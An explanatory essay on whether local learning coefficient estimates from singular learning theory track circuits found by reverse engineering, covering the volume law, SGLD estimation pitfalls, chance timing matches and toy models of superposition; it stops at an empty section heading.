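# Testing learning-coefficient measurements against circuits already known from reverse engineering

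## Learning coefficients, circuits, and what would count as agreement

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a neural network's parameters can move without raising its error. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have estimated the LLC throughout the training of small networks. The estimates rise, fall and level off, sometimes at about the time the network acquires a new ability.

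Some of these researchers hope to turn that into a detector of abrupt changes inside a network during training. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) present the estimation techniques as a first generation of such detectors and expect them to become "a fixture in the alignment toolkit". People reverse-engineer networks by hand, one task and one stage of training at a time, while a geometric measurement can run automatically throughout training. But a change in the measurement does not identify its cause. The most direct check is to take the measurement in networks whose internal mechanisms people have already worked out by other means: toy models of superposition, modular addition, sorting and in-context regression, induction heads, and bracket matching in the language model Pythia-1B.

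### Parameters, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. For language models, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

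Training begins from random parameters. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes which direction in parameter space lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, then moves the parameters slightly in that direction. Researchers periodically save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints, so anyone can examine the model at different points in its training.

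The loss of a network with $d$ parameters can be pictured as a landscape over a $d$-dimensional space, where each point is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Training is a noisy walk downhill. The landscape is degenerate where moving in some directions leaves the height unchanged, or nearly so, and large networks have many such directions.

### Circuits and ablation

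Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which keep a vector for each position in the text. Attention heads and MLPs read these vectors and add their outputs back to them. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one, while an MLP (a small ordinary network inside each layer) processes the vector at each position separately. These running totals are called the residual stream.

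A circuit is a set of such components that together carry out an identifiable computation, along with the quantities they compute and pass on. To explain how a model closes brackets correctly, for example, one would want to know which components record the open brackets, which look up the most recent one, and which turn the result into a prediction.

A researcher who suspects that a head belongs to a circuit can test this by ablation, which means running the network with the head's output replaced by zero, or by its average over many inputs, and measuring how much the prediction changes. If accuracy on the task collapses, the network was relying on the head. A finer test removes only the part of the output that encodes one quantity, such as the type of the last open bracket, and compares the damage with that from removing randomly chosen parts of the same size. Intervening matters because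 a simple linear fit can often recover a quantity from a network's internal vectors even though the network doesn't use it. For this reason, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) accepts a circuit only on the evidence of interventions.

Ablation also has weaknesses. The same authors note that its result depends on the replacement value, how one groups the components, and which output one measures. Redundancy is a worse problem, because when two heads write the same information, deleting either one does little and only deleting both reveals their shared role. A "known" circuit is therefore a well-supported hypothesis about the network. It is usable as a yardstick for the LLC because the people who established it did so without using the LLC.

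### The volume law

Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss $L$, where $L$ is the average over the whole data distribution and not just over the training sample. Draw a small ball around $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of those parameter settings in the ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so does the volume. Watanabe found the form that this shrinkage takes, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

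$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, which is always a positive rational number. The constant $c$ does not matter for what follows, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m=1$, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases, so many nearby settings are almost as good as the minimum, and the minimum is highly degenerate.

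Three small cases show how the exponent behaves.

Suppose first that the data determine every parameter and that $L = a_1w_1^2 + \dots + a_dw_d^2$, with all the $a_i$ positive. The settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ fill an ellipsoid that extends $\sqrt{\varepsilon/a_i}$ along the $i$-th axis. Multiplying these $d$ distances gives a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$, half the number of parameters. The steepnesses $a_i$ affect only the constant $c$. Making the valley a hundred times steeper therefore leaves its LLC unchanged, which is why Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, warn against thinking of the LLC as the broadness of a basin.

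If the loss is $L = (u+v)^2$, the two parameters matter only through their sum, so raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ satisfy $|u+v| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while the ball fixes its length. The strip's area is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$ even though there are two parameters, because the data constrain only one direction.

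The third case has one parameter and $L = u^4$. Here the condition is $|u| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The data constrain $u$, but only weakly. The second derivative of $u^4$ at zero is zero, so a method that uses only curvature would treat $u$ as if it had no effect on the loss. The LLC distinguishes these cases because a quadratic direction contributes $1/2$, a quartic one $1/4$, and an unused one $0$.

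Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10,000 in the two-parameter version of the first case, by 100 for the strip, and by only 10 for the quartic interval. The logarithm in the formula appears when flat directions cross. For $L = u^2v^2$, the minima are the points on the two axes. The extra room near where the axes cross makes the area proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

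Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in bits. Halving an already small tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify where in the ball the parameters must lie. In this sense the LLC measures complexity, but only relative to the particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model whose output is $w^8f_1 + (1-w^8)f_2$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At $w=1$ the model computes the identity and $\lambda = 1/2$. At $w=0$ it computes the lookup table, the loss grows like $w^{16}$, and $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table has a much lower LLC even though it is intuitively the more complicated function. They admit that the example feels contrived, since a real network's parameters act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. But it shows that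 a fall in the LLC doesn't by itself imply that the network found a simpler algorithm.

A second caution is that the definition requires a local minimum at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss. The theory adds technical conditions that Lau and colleagues can guarantee for synthetic data but not for real data. Researchers also apply the estimator to checkpoints from the middle of training, which are usually not minima. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem in their own measurements by replacing the usual loss with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the perturbed model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint by construction, which makes the checkpoint a minimum.

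### Why a posterior trades loss against degeneracy

The theoretical reason for expecting $\lambda$ to matter in learning comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters and, after seeing $n$ samples, reweights each setting according to how well it explains them. The result is the posterior. For a region $W$ of parameter space around a minimum $w^*$, define the free energy $F_n(W)$ as minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so that low free energy means a large share of the posterior. For large $n$,

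$$F_n(W) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ samples and the formula leaves out terms of order $\log\log n$ and smaller.

The first term measures how well the best point in the region fits. The second follows from the volume law. With $n$ samples, a setting keeps appreciable weight only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the best, and such settings fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of that volume is the second term, $\lambda\log n$. A region can therefore have a large share of the posterior either by containing an excellent fit or by containing a great many decent ones.

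More data favors the region with lower loss, even if its LLC is higher, because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$. Suppose region B's loss is 0.01 lower than region A's and its LLC is 2 higher. At 100 samples, B's advantage from better fit is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ and its penalty for complexity is $2\log 100 \approx 9.2$, so A holds nearly all the posterior. At 10,000 samples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is about 18. The two are equal near 1,460 samples, and around that point the posterior moves from A to B quite suddenly. Watanabe's theory treats such jumps as phase transitions.

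Training with SGD does not draw samples from a Bayesian posterior. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) say that jumps in the posterior and jumps in a training run have no necessary relation. A high barrier between two regions can stop SGD from ever making a transition that occurs in the posterior. They hypothesize that every jump in training has a corresponding Bayesian jump. The free-energy formula is therefore a reason to track $\lambda$ during training, but it does not guarantee what the LLC curve will show.

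### The claim, and its missing sign

The claim being tested is that when a circuit forms, the loss geometry around the parameters changes in a way the LLC detects.

Ji and colleagues give the plainest argument that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ rises when a component becomes part of a circuit. If nothing downstream depends on a component, its weights can change without affecting the predictions. Once the component carries out part of a computation, removing its output harms the predictions more, and displacing its weights raises the loss faster. Some directions in weight space that were free become constrained, and each adds at most $1/2$ to $\lambda$.

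The worked cases suggest two ways that learning coefficients and known circuits could disagree. A fully constrained component can keep growing in influence, which would steepen a valley in the loss without changing the exponent $\lambda$. Parameters can also fall out of use without changing what the network computes, which lowers $\lambda$ by up to $1/2$ per parameter even though no circuit is involved.

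The LLC can rise or fall as a network learns. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues see the estimated LLC rise as the loss falls, with each improvement constraining parameters that had been free to vary. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe the opposite for modular addition, where the network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises, a delay called grokking. On their account, the network moves from a region of higher LLC to one of lower LLC. Both accounts are plausible, because learning a new mechanism constrains parameters, while replacing a messy mechanism with a tidier one frees them. The free-energy formula permits either change, since lowering $\lambda$ at equal loss also lowers the free energy. Hoogland and colleagues found rises and falls within the same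 training runs, and they call a full theoretical account of the falls "an open problem".

It matters whether the researchers wrote down whether they expected $\lambda$ to rise or fall before they looked at the curve, because a theory that can explain either result afterwards has not predicted either. They can work out the expected direction in very small systems by counting constrained directions or calculating $\lambda$ exactly, but nobody yet knows how to do this for a language model.

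### How easily timing matches by chance

The usual evidence for the claim is a pair of plots showing that the LLC estimate changes direction at about the same training step that some sign of the circuit appears. This match in timing is the first thing to look for, but it is weak evidence on its own.

Suppose an LLC curve has five turning points, and a researcher counts an event as a match if it falls inside a window around any of them, with each window covering a tenth of the run. An event at a random moment misses any given window with probability 0.9. If the turning points are independent, the event misses all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so it matches at least one about 41% of the time. If the windows don't overlap, the chance of a match is 50%. If each window instead extends a tenth of the run on either side of its turning point, and the turning points are independent,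 the chance is 67%.

A tenth of a run is less generous than it may sound, because researchers generally plot training against the logarithm of the step. Hoogland and colleagues locate their turning points, which are plateaus in the curve, on that scale. In a run of 100,000 steps, the tenth of the logarithmic axis that starts at step 10,000 ends at about step 31,600.

A researcher can also start from a turning point in the curve and look for an event to match it. Suppose they check ten measures of the network's behaviour, each with one abrupt change at a random time. If each change independently has a 10% chance of falling close enough to the turn to count as a match, the probability of at least one match is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%.

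None of these figures estimates the error rate of an actual study, because real events do not fall at random and some published matches are much tighter than a tenth of a run. With windows of a hundredth of a run, the 41% drops to about 5%. A match is easy to get by chance when the windows are wide and nobody named the event in advance, and it quickly becomes harder as either condition changes.

### What else agreement would require

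Periods when no circuit forms matter as much to the test as periods when one does. If the LLC estimate also turns during them, a turn is only weak evidence that a circuit is forming. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings and found that these alone shifted the estimated LLC, even among runs whose training loss had reached zero. Changing the learning rate halfway through a run might therefore turn the estimate for reasons unrelated to any circuit. Hoogland and colleagues divided each of their two training runs into five stages and found no significant change to associate with the last stage of either run. Their measures may have missed something, since it is harder to prove that no circuit formed than to find one that did.

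Agreement on location is a stricter requirement than agreement on timing. An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part of it changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced versions of the measure that apply to one component at a time, so researchers can test whether the signal comes from the heads that ablation identifies. Ji and colleagues include both location and timing in their definition of agreement. At a single checkpoint, the geometric measure should rank the components as ablation does, and across checkpoints the two should change at the same times. They also warn that if the geometry of every component drifts together during training, each component's curve will correlate with the growth of its own circuit role, but about as well with the growth of another's. A fair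 test therefore compares a component's match to its own ablation curve with its match to those of other components.

Repeating the experiment with different seeds helps rule out a chance match in a single run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters, so a new seed gives a fresh network trained in the same way. A coincidence with a 41% chance of occurring in one run would occur in all of five independent runs only about 1% of the time. But when runs share a learning-rate schedule, two unrelated changes can both happen early in every run. The informative seeds are those in which the circuit forms unusually early or late, because the turn in the LLC should move with it if the two are related.

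Even a result that survives all this may show nothing that a quantity that is easier to compute would not have shown. The loss often drops when a circuit forms. The Hessian trace, which sums the curvatures of the loss, and the Fisher trace, which does the same for the change in the model's predictions, are standard quantities that do not require singular learning theory. Ji and colleagues argue that near a trained network any LLC estimate is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections, so finding out whether it carries extra information requires computing both and comparing them. If it carries none, the LLC estimate could still be useful for detecting circuits as a measure of curvature, but its success would not be evidence for the theory behind it.

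The last requirement is that the circuit and the LLC respond together to intervention, because even a tight correlation over training could arise from a third process that drives both. Researchers could train a second network on data without the structure that makes the circuit useful, so that the circuit never forms, and check that the corresponding turn in the LLC curve disappears while the rest of the curve stays roughly the same. They could also delay the circuit's formation and check whether the turn comes later too. Hoogland and colleagues leave testing for a causal connection to future work.

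A comparison can fail on one of these counts because the claim is false, because the circuit is only part of the mechanism, or because the measurement is inaccurate. Nobody can compute the LLC of a realistic network from its definition, so researchers estimate it with a noisy gradient sampler called SGLD. Badly chosen sampler settings can produce an LLC curve that reflects the sampler more than the network.

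## How the learning coefficient is estimated

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the only known way to compute an LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead estimate it by moving the parameters at random around a trained setting and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If the parameters can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, the average rise is small and the estimate is low.

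### From volumes to an average loss

The volume law explains why we can estimate an exponent from an average loss. Suppose we draw parameter settings near a minimum $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau\ell}$, where $\ell$ is a setting's loss minus the loss at $w^*$, and $\tau$ is the inverse temperature. The higher $\tau$ is, the more the draws concentrate at low loss.

When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of settings with a loss increase below $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell^{\lambda}$, so the density of settings at a loss increase of $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell^{\lambda-1}$. Weighting this density by $e^{-\tau\ell}$ gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/\tau$, so multiplying the average loss increase by $\tau$ gives $\lambda$. A quadratic direction contributes $1/2$ however steep it is, because a steeper direction raises the loss more at a given distance from the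 minimum but also keeps the draws closer to the minimum, and these two effects cancel.

Lau and colleagues arrive at the same recipe from the free energy, which is roughly $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$. The free energy is hard to compute, but Watanabe showed that one can approximate it by averaging $nL_n$ over a tempered posterior, meaning one that raises the likelihood of the data to a power $\beta$. The right power is $\beta = 1/\log n$. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ and dividing by $\log n$ gives the estimated LLC:

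$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr)$$

Here $n\beta$ plays the part of $\tau$. The average runs over settings drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\bigr)$$

The second term pulls the draws back towards $w^*$ with localisation strength $\gamma$. It replaces the hard-edged ball in the definition of the LLC, which is awkward to sample from. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this leaves the exponent unchanged for suitable values of $\gamma$, but they have not proved it or worked out which values are suitable.

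### Drawing the samples

SGLD produces the draws. It resembles ordinary training with two additions, a pull back to the starting point and deliberate noise. Each step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\bigl[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\bigr] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch of examples.

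A run of the sampler, called a chain, starts at the checkpoint and records the batch loss at every step before moving. The researcher discards the first part of the record, the burn-in, and averages the rest. Subtracting the loss at the checkpoint from this average and multiplying the difference by $n\beta$ gives the estimate. Researchers usually run several chains from the same checkpoint with different noise.

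Using batches reduces the compute for each step to about that of a training step, but it adds extra noise. To see whether this noise matters, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset and can reject inaccurate steps. On a small network, the two gave similar estimates for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000.

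### Which directions the estimate counts

When the loss is exactly quadratic, we can calculate what the sampler should return. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, a displacement $u$ raises the loss by $\frac12\mu u^2$, and the sampler draws $u$ from a Gaussian with variance $1/(\tau\mu+\gamma)$. The average loss increase is $\frac12\mu$ times that variance, and multiplying by $\tau$ gives $\frac12\,\tau\mu/(\tau\mu+\gamma)$.

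Ji and colleagues write $\gamma$ as $1/r^2$. The sampling radius $r$ is the standard deviation the draws would have if only the localising term acted on them. Summing over all directions then gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}$$

A direction contributes almost $1/2$ if its curvature is far above $1/(\tau r^2)$, exactly $1/4$ if its curvature equals that threshold, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below it. If three directions have curvatures 10,000, 1 and 0, the true LLC is 1 because only the first two are constrained.

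| $\tau r^2$ | From $\mu=10{,}000$ | From $\mu=1$ | From $\mu=0$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.995 |

The estimate depends on the temperature used to count the directions. In this example, it settles near 1 once $\tau r^2$ is large enough. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures, and the count was still growing when they raised $\tau r^2$ to a million. When every $\tau r^2\mu_i$ is small, the estimate is close to $\frac12\tau r^2\sum_i\mu_i$, a multiple of the Hessian trace.

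The estimated LLC can therefore rise when the LLC does not. If a direction's curvature grows from 1 to 100 during training, its contribution to the estimate at $\tau r^2=1$ rises from 0.25 to 0.495, even though the direction was constrained throughout.

The temperature used in practice is often far from the one recommended in theory. For a million examples, setting $\beta=1/\log n$ gives $n\beta\approx 72{,}000$. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses $n\beta=30$, which the rule would give for about 150 examples. The same value appears in the example code of *DevInterp*, the software library that Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) released for these measurements. A low $n\beta$ makes the sampler easier to run but leaves out more weakly constrained directions unless the localisation is loosened to match.

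### Step size, chain length and localisation

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough in the time available and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the loss up and the estimate comes out too high, or the numbers overflow. As a check, they compute how often MALA would have accepted the chain's steps and aim for 90 to 95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error and calls for smaller steps. (Their appendix recommends larger steps in that case, which contradicts its own explanation and is presumably a slip.)

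The chain also has to run until the recorded loss stops rising. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate, and the quadratic case shows why. The chain settles quickly in steep directions and slowly in shallow ones, but uses the same step size in both. With curvatures of 10,000 and 1 and weak localisation, the largest step size that is stable in the steep direction leaves the chain needing about 5,000 steps to lose its dependence on the starting point in the shallow one. The recorded loss can look nearly flat while the chain is still spreading in the shallow directions.

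Chain length, rather than the localising term, can limit how far the samples spread. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reports settings chosen by a sweep and by inspecting loss traces: 8 chains of 4,000 steps with a step size of 0.00005 and $\gamma=0.01$, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. That $\gamma$ would allow each parameter a standard deviation of 10, but in a direction where the loss is flat, 4,000 steps of noise produce a variance of only 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. The chain ends long before the localising term has much effect, so a longer run would also sample a larger neighbourhood. Ji and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for any quadratic loss, where each direction's contribution depends on the curvature, the step size and the run length.

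Stronger localisation keeps the chain close to the checkpoint, but if $\gamma$ is too large, the draws mostly reflect the Gaussian pull and depend little on the loss. If $\gamma$ is too small, the chain can drift into a region of lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative. For chains that drift or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and a longer chain. Drift is also a problem in large models such as Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues found that SGLD chains left the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

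Running several chains shows how much of the estimate is sampling noise, but not whether the settings bias it, because all the chains share the same settings. If every chain is too short, their estimates can be close to each other and all be too low.

Estimates from different checkpoints are comparable only if the sampler settings stay the same, but settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another. In their image-classifier experiments, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once per set of experiments, kept those settings for every checkpoint, and removed the occasional negative or divergent result by hand. Timaeus, the research organisation behind *DevInterp*, has described LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science".

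### One component, or one kind of data

Wang and colleagues defined two refinements of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC freezes every weight outside a chosen component, such as one attention head, and applies the volume law only to the component's weights. The data-refined LLC keeps all the weights free but measures the loss on a chosen data distribution, such as computer code instead of general text. One can also combine the two, for example to measure how tightly code constrains one head.

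Refined LLCs use almost the same estimator as the ordinary LLC. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler updates only the component's weights. For a data-refined LLC, both the gradients and the recorded losses come from the chosen data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a related stability result for truncations of the data distribution that hardly affect the gradients. If two chains start at the same point and use the same noise, one with the original data and one with the truncated data, they are likely to stay within a calculable distance of each other. The result requires large batches and limits on the step size.

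Weight-refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole. For $L=(u+v)^2$, each parameter alone has an LLC of $1/2$, and so does the pair, because the loss depends only on $u+v$. The sum of the individual LLCs is therefore too large. Redundancy can make it too small. Ji and colleagues consider a model with output $a+b-ab$, trained to output 1, at the point $a=b=1$. Changing either parameter alone has no effect on the output, so each has a weight-refined LLC of 0. But if $a$ changes by $u$ and $b$ by $v$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, so the pair has an LLC of $1/2$, which measuring each parameter separately would miss.

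Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that estimated values are accurate in transformers, but they have reason to believe that a head with a higher estimate than another probably also has a higher true weight-refined LLC. Under the quadratic formula, this ordering can be wrong at a single temperature. Suppose head A has one constrained direction of curvature 10,000 and head B has two of curvature 0.01, so the true values are $1/2$ and 1. At $\tau r^2=1$ the order is wrong, with estimates of 0.50 for A and 0.01 for B. At $\tau r^2=10{,}000$ the estimates are 0.50 and 0.99, which is the right order. Repeating a comparison at several temperatures would reveal such a reversal.

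### Tests where the true value is known

Deep linear networks are the main test case for learning-coefficient estimates. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's parameters are highly degenerate, since doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves the output unchanged. Miki Aoyagi derived the exact learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

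Lau and colleagues generated several hundred random deep linear networks, ranging from roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range. The estimates were accurate at minima that SGD had found as well as at those the researchers had constructed.

This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but it has two limits. First, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among the network's global minima, and Lau and colleagues expect, but do not know, that the minima they sampled have about the same LLC. Second, they tuned the sampler separately for each size of network, using guidance drawn largely from their experience with deep linear networks, so the test doesn't show that the same guidance works for transformers. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark from deep linear networks, in which points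 within one network can have different known LLCs. They tried five samplers, and the most accurate was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so eases the conflict between steep and shallow directions.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a two-matrix network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width $r$. The theoretical LLC is half the dimension of the set of rank-$r$ matrices, or $-0.5r^2+100r$. A quadratic curve fitted to the estimates had the terms $-0.429r^2+87.342r$. The curve has the right shape, but these terms give values 11 to 13% too low at every width. At $r=50$, they give about 3,295 instead of the theoretical 3,750. One would expect an underestimate if the temperature were too high or the chain too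 short.

For his other test with a theoretical value, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree $d$, up to 1,000, to 500 data points. Different coefficients give different polynomials, so the model has no degeneracy and its LLC should be about $d/2$ (strictly $(d+1)/2$, counting the constant term). The estimates were lower than this, and they fell further when he narrowed the input interval. He suggests that different coefficients can produce the same function on a restricted interval, which would make the model degenerate.

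That explanation cannot be right, because two distinct polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points and so cannot agree on a whole interval, however narrow. Two other explanations fit the results better. First, 500 data points cannot constrain more than 500 coefficients, so with that many coefficients the loss on the sample has flat directions even though the average loss over all inputs does not. Second, many coefficients have almost no effect. If inputs lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, changing the coefficient of $x^{20}$ by 1 changes the output by less than a millionth and the squared error by less than $10^{-12}$, so at any practical temperature that direction would add essentially nothing to the estimate. Narrowing the interval makes high powers smaller still, which accounts for the lower estimates without any true degeneracy.

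The same ambiguity affects low estimates in real networks. Lau and colleagues estimate an LLC of about 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters. The network may be very degenerate, but some of the gap between the estimate and $d/2$ could come from directions too shallow for the sampler to detect.

### Why there is no guarantee

No theorem ensures that SGLD samples correctly around a degenerate minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the existing guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate it. The problem already appears for $L=u^4$, whose gradient is $4u^3$. Once $|u|$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{\eta\tau}$, a step back towards the minimum overshoots and lands further out on the other side. The next overshoot is larger, and the chain diverges. Short chains that start at the minimum may rarely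 get that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard SGLD's good local results as an unexplained empirical fact.

A chain can also drift along the set of minima without raising the loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that SGLD with small steps is pulled from less degenerate parts of that set towards more degenerate ones, and that the pull is extremely strong near the more degenerate parts. A long chain might therefore estimate the learning coefficient of a more degenerate point near the checkpoint instead of the checkpoint's own. The theory covers smooth (analytic) losses, so it does not apply directly to networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU.

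### Checkpoints that are not minima

Most checkpoints from the middle of training lie on a slope, where a large share of the nearby settings has lower loss than the checkpoint. The volume of settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the checkpoint's then doesn't shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so the volume law gives no meaningful exponent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore treats the estimate as an approximate LLC only near a local minimum. The problem can also affect data-refined estimates at the end of training, since a minimum of the loss on the training data need not be a minimum of the loss on code.

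The sampler returns an estimate even when the checkpoint is not at a minimum of the loss. Ji and colleagues derive this estimate for a quadratic loss of curvature 1 whose minimum lies a distance $b$ from the checkpoint. With $n\beta=100$ and $\gamma=1$, their formula gives approximately $0.495-50b^2$. At $b=0$ this is close to the true value of $1/2$. At $b=0.1$ the estimate is slightly below zero, although the checkpoint's loss is only 0.005 above the minimum.

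The error in this example is about $n\beta$ times the loss reduction still available nearby. If the same holds for a network, an available reduction of 0.1 lowers the estimate by about 3 when $n\beta=30$ and by about 7,200 when $n\beta=72{,}000$, provided that the chain moves downhill. This is a good reason to use a low $n\beta$ during training. The loss often falls quickly while a circuit forms, so a dip in the estimated LLC at that point could come from the slope rather than a change in degeneracy.

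One response is to reinterpret the estimate. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes an approach that treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model, with the localising term setting the neighbourhood's extent. The estimate then describes how the loss behaves in that neighbourhood at the chosen temperature, whether or not an exponent exists. Another response is to change the loss. Ji and colleagues do this by measuring divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same kind of divergence to estimate the local volume directly. This method needs no localising term and far fewer samples than SGLD, but it gives the volume at one tolerance, which depends on how steep the valley is as well as on how many directions are free.

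## Toy models of superposition

The toy model of superposition is a favourable place to test the LLC because it is small enough that one can find the LLC of several of its solutions by counting, without a sampler. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* lists it and deep linear networks as the settings where predicted phase transitions are easiest to confirm.

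### Why the solutions are polygons

The model takes a list of numbers $x$, one for each feature, squeezes it into a shorter list, and tries to reconstruct the original. Its output is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the input and its transpose $W^\top$ expands the result. The vector $b$ adds a constant, called a bias, to each output, and ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Chen and colleagues mostly study a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. Its inputs are as sparse as possible, with exactly one randomly chosen feature active at a time, at a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

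With two hidden dimensions, each column $W_i$ of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents feature $i$. When only feature $i$ is active, with value $x_i$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\,W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)$. Output $i$ should equal $x_i$, which favours arrows of length about 1. Every other output should be zero, which is easy if the arrows are at least 90° apart, because then $W_i\cdot W_j$ is zero or negative. Four features therefore fit perfectly, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a square.

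A fifth arrow has to come within 90° of a neighbour. Negative biases let ReLU remove most of the resulting interference, and longer arrows compensate for the biases. In the pentagon solution, the arrows have length 1.17 and the biases are −0.28. A feature at full strength produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour's. The neighbours' outputs stay at zero when the feature's strength is below about 0.67, but its own output is also zero below a strength of 0.21. In the more crowded hexagon, the arrows have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.62. A feature at full strength produces 0.25 at each neighbour's output, and its own output is zero below a strength of 0.35.

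Chen and colleagues call these solutions $k$-gons. They proved that the 5-gon and the 6-gon are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The 5-gon leaves out one feature, which adds $1/18$, or 0.0556, to the loss, because the average of $x^2$ is $1/3$ and the feature is active in one input out of six. This is most of the 5-gon's total loss of 0.0687. The 6-gon represents all six features, each less accurately, and has a total loss of 0.0482.

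An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, notes that the toy model can also be read as a set of very simple circuits, each of which copies one feature to its own output. On that reading, moving from the pentagon to the hexagon adds a sixth copying circuit, which is directly visible in the weights.

### Counting constrained directions

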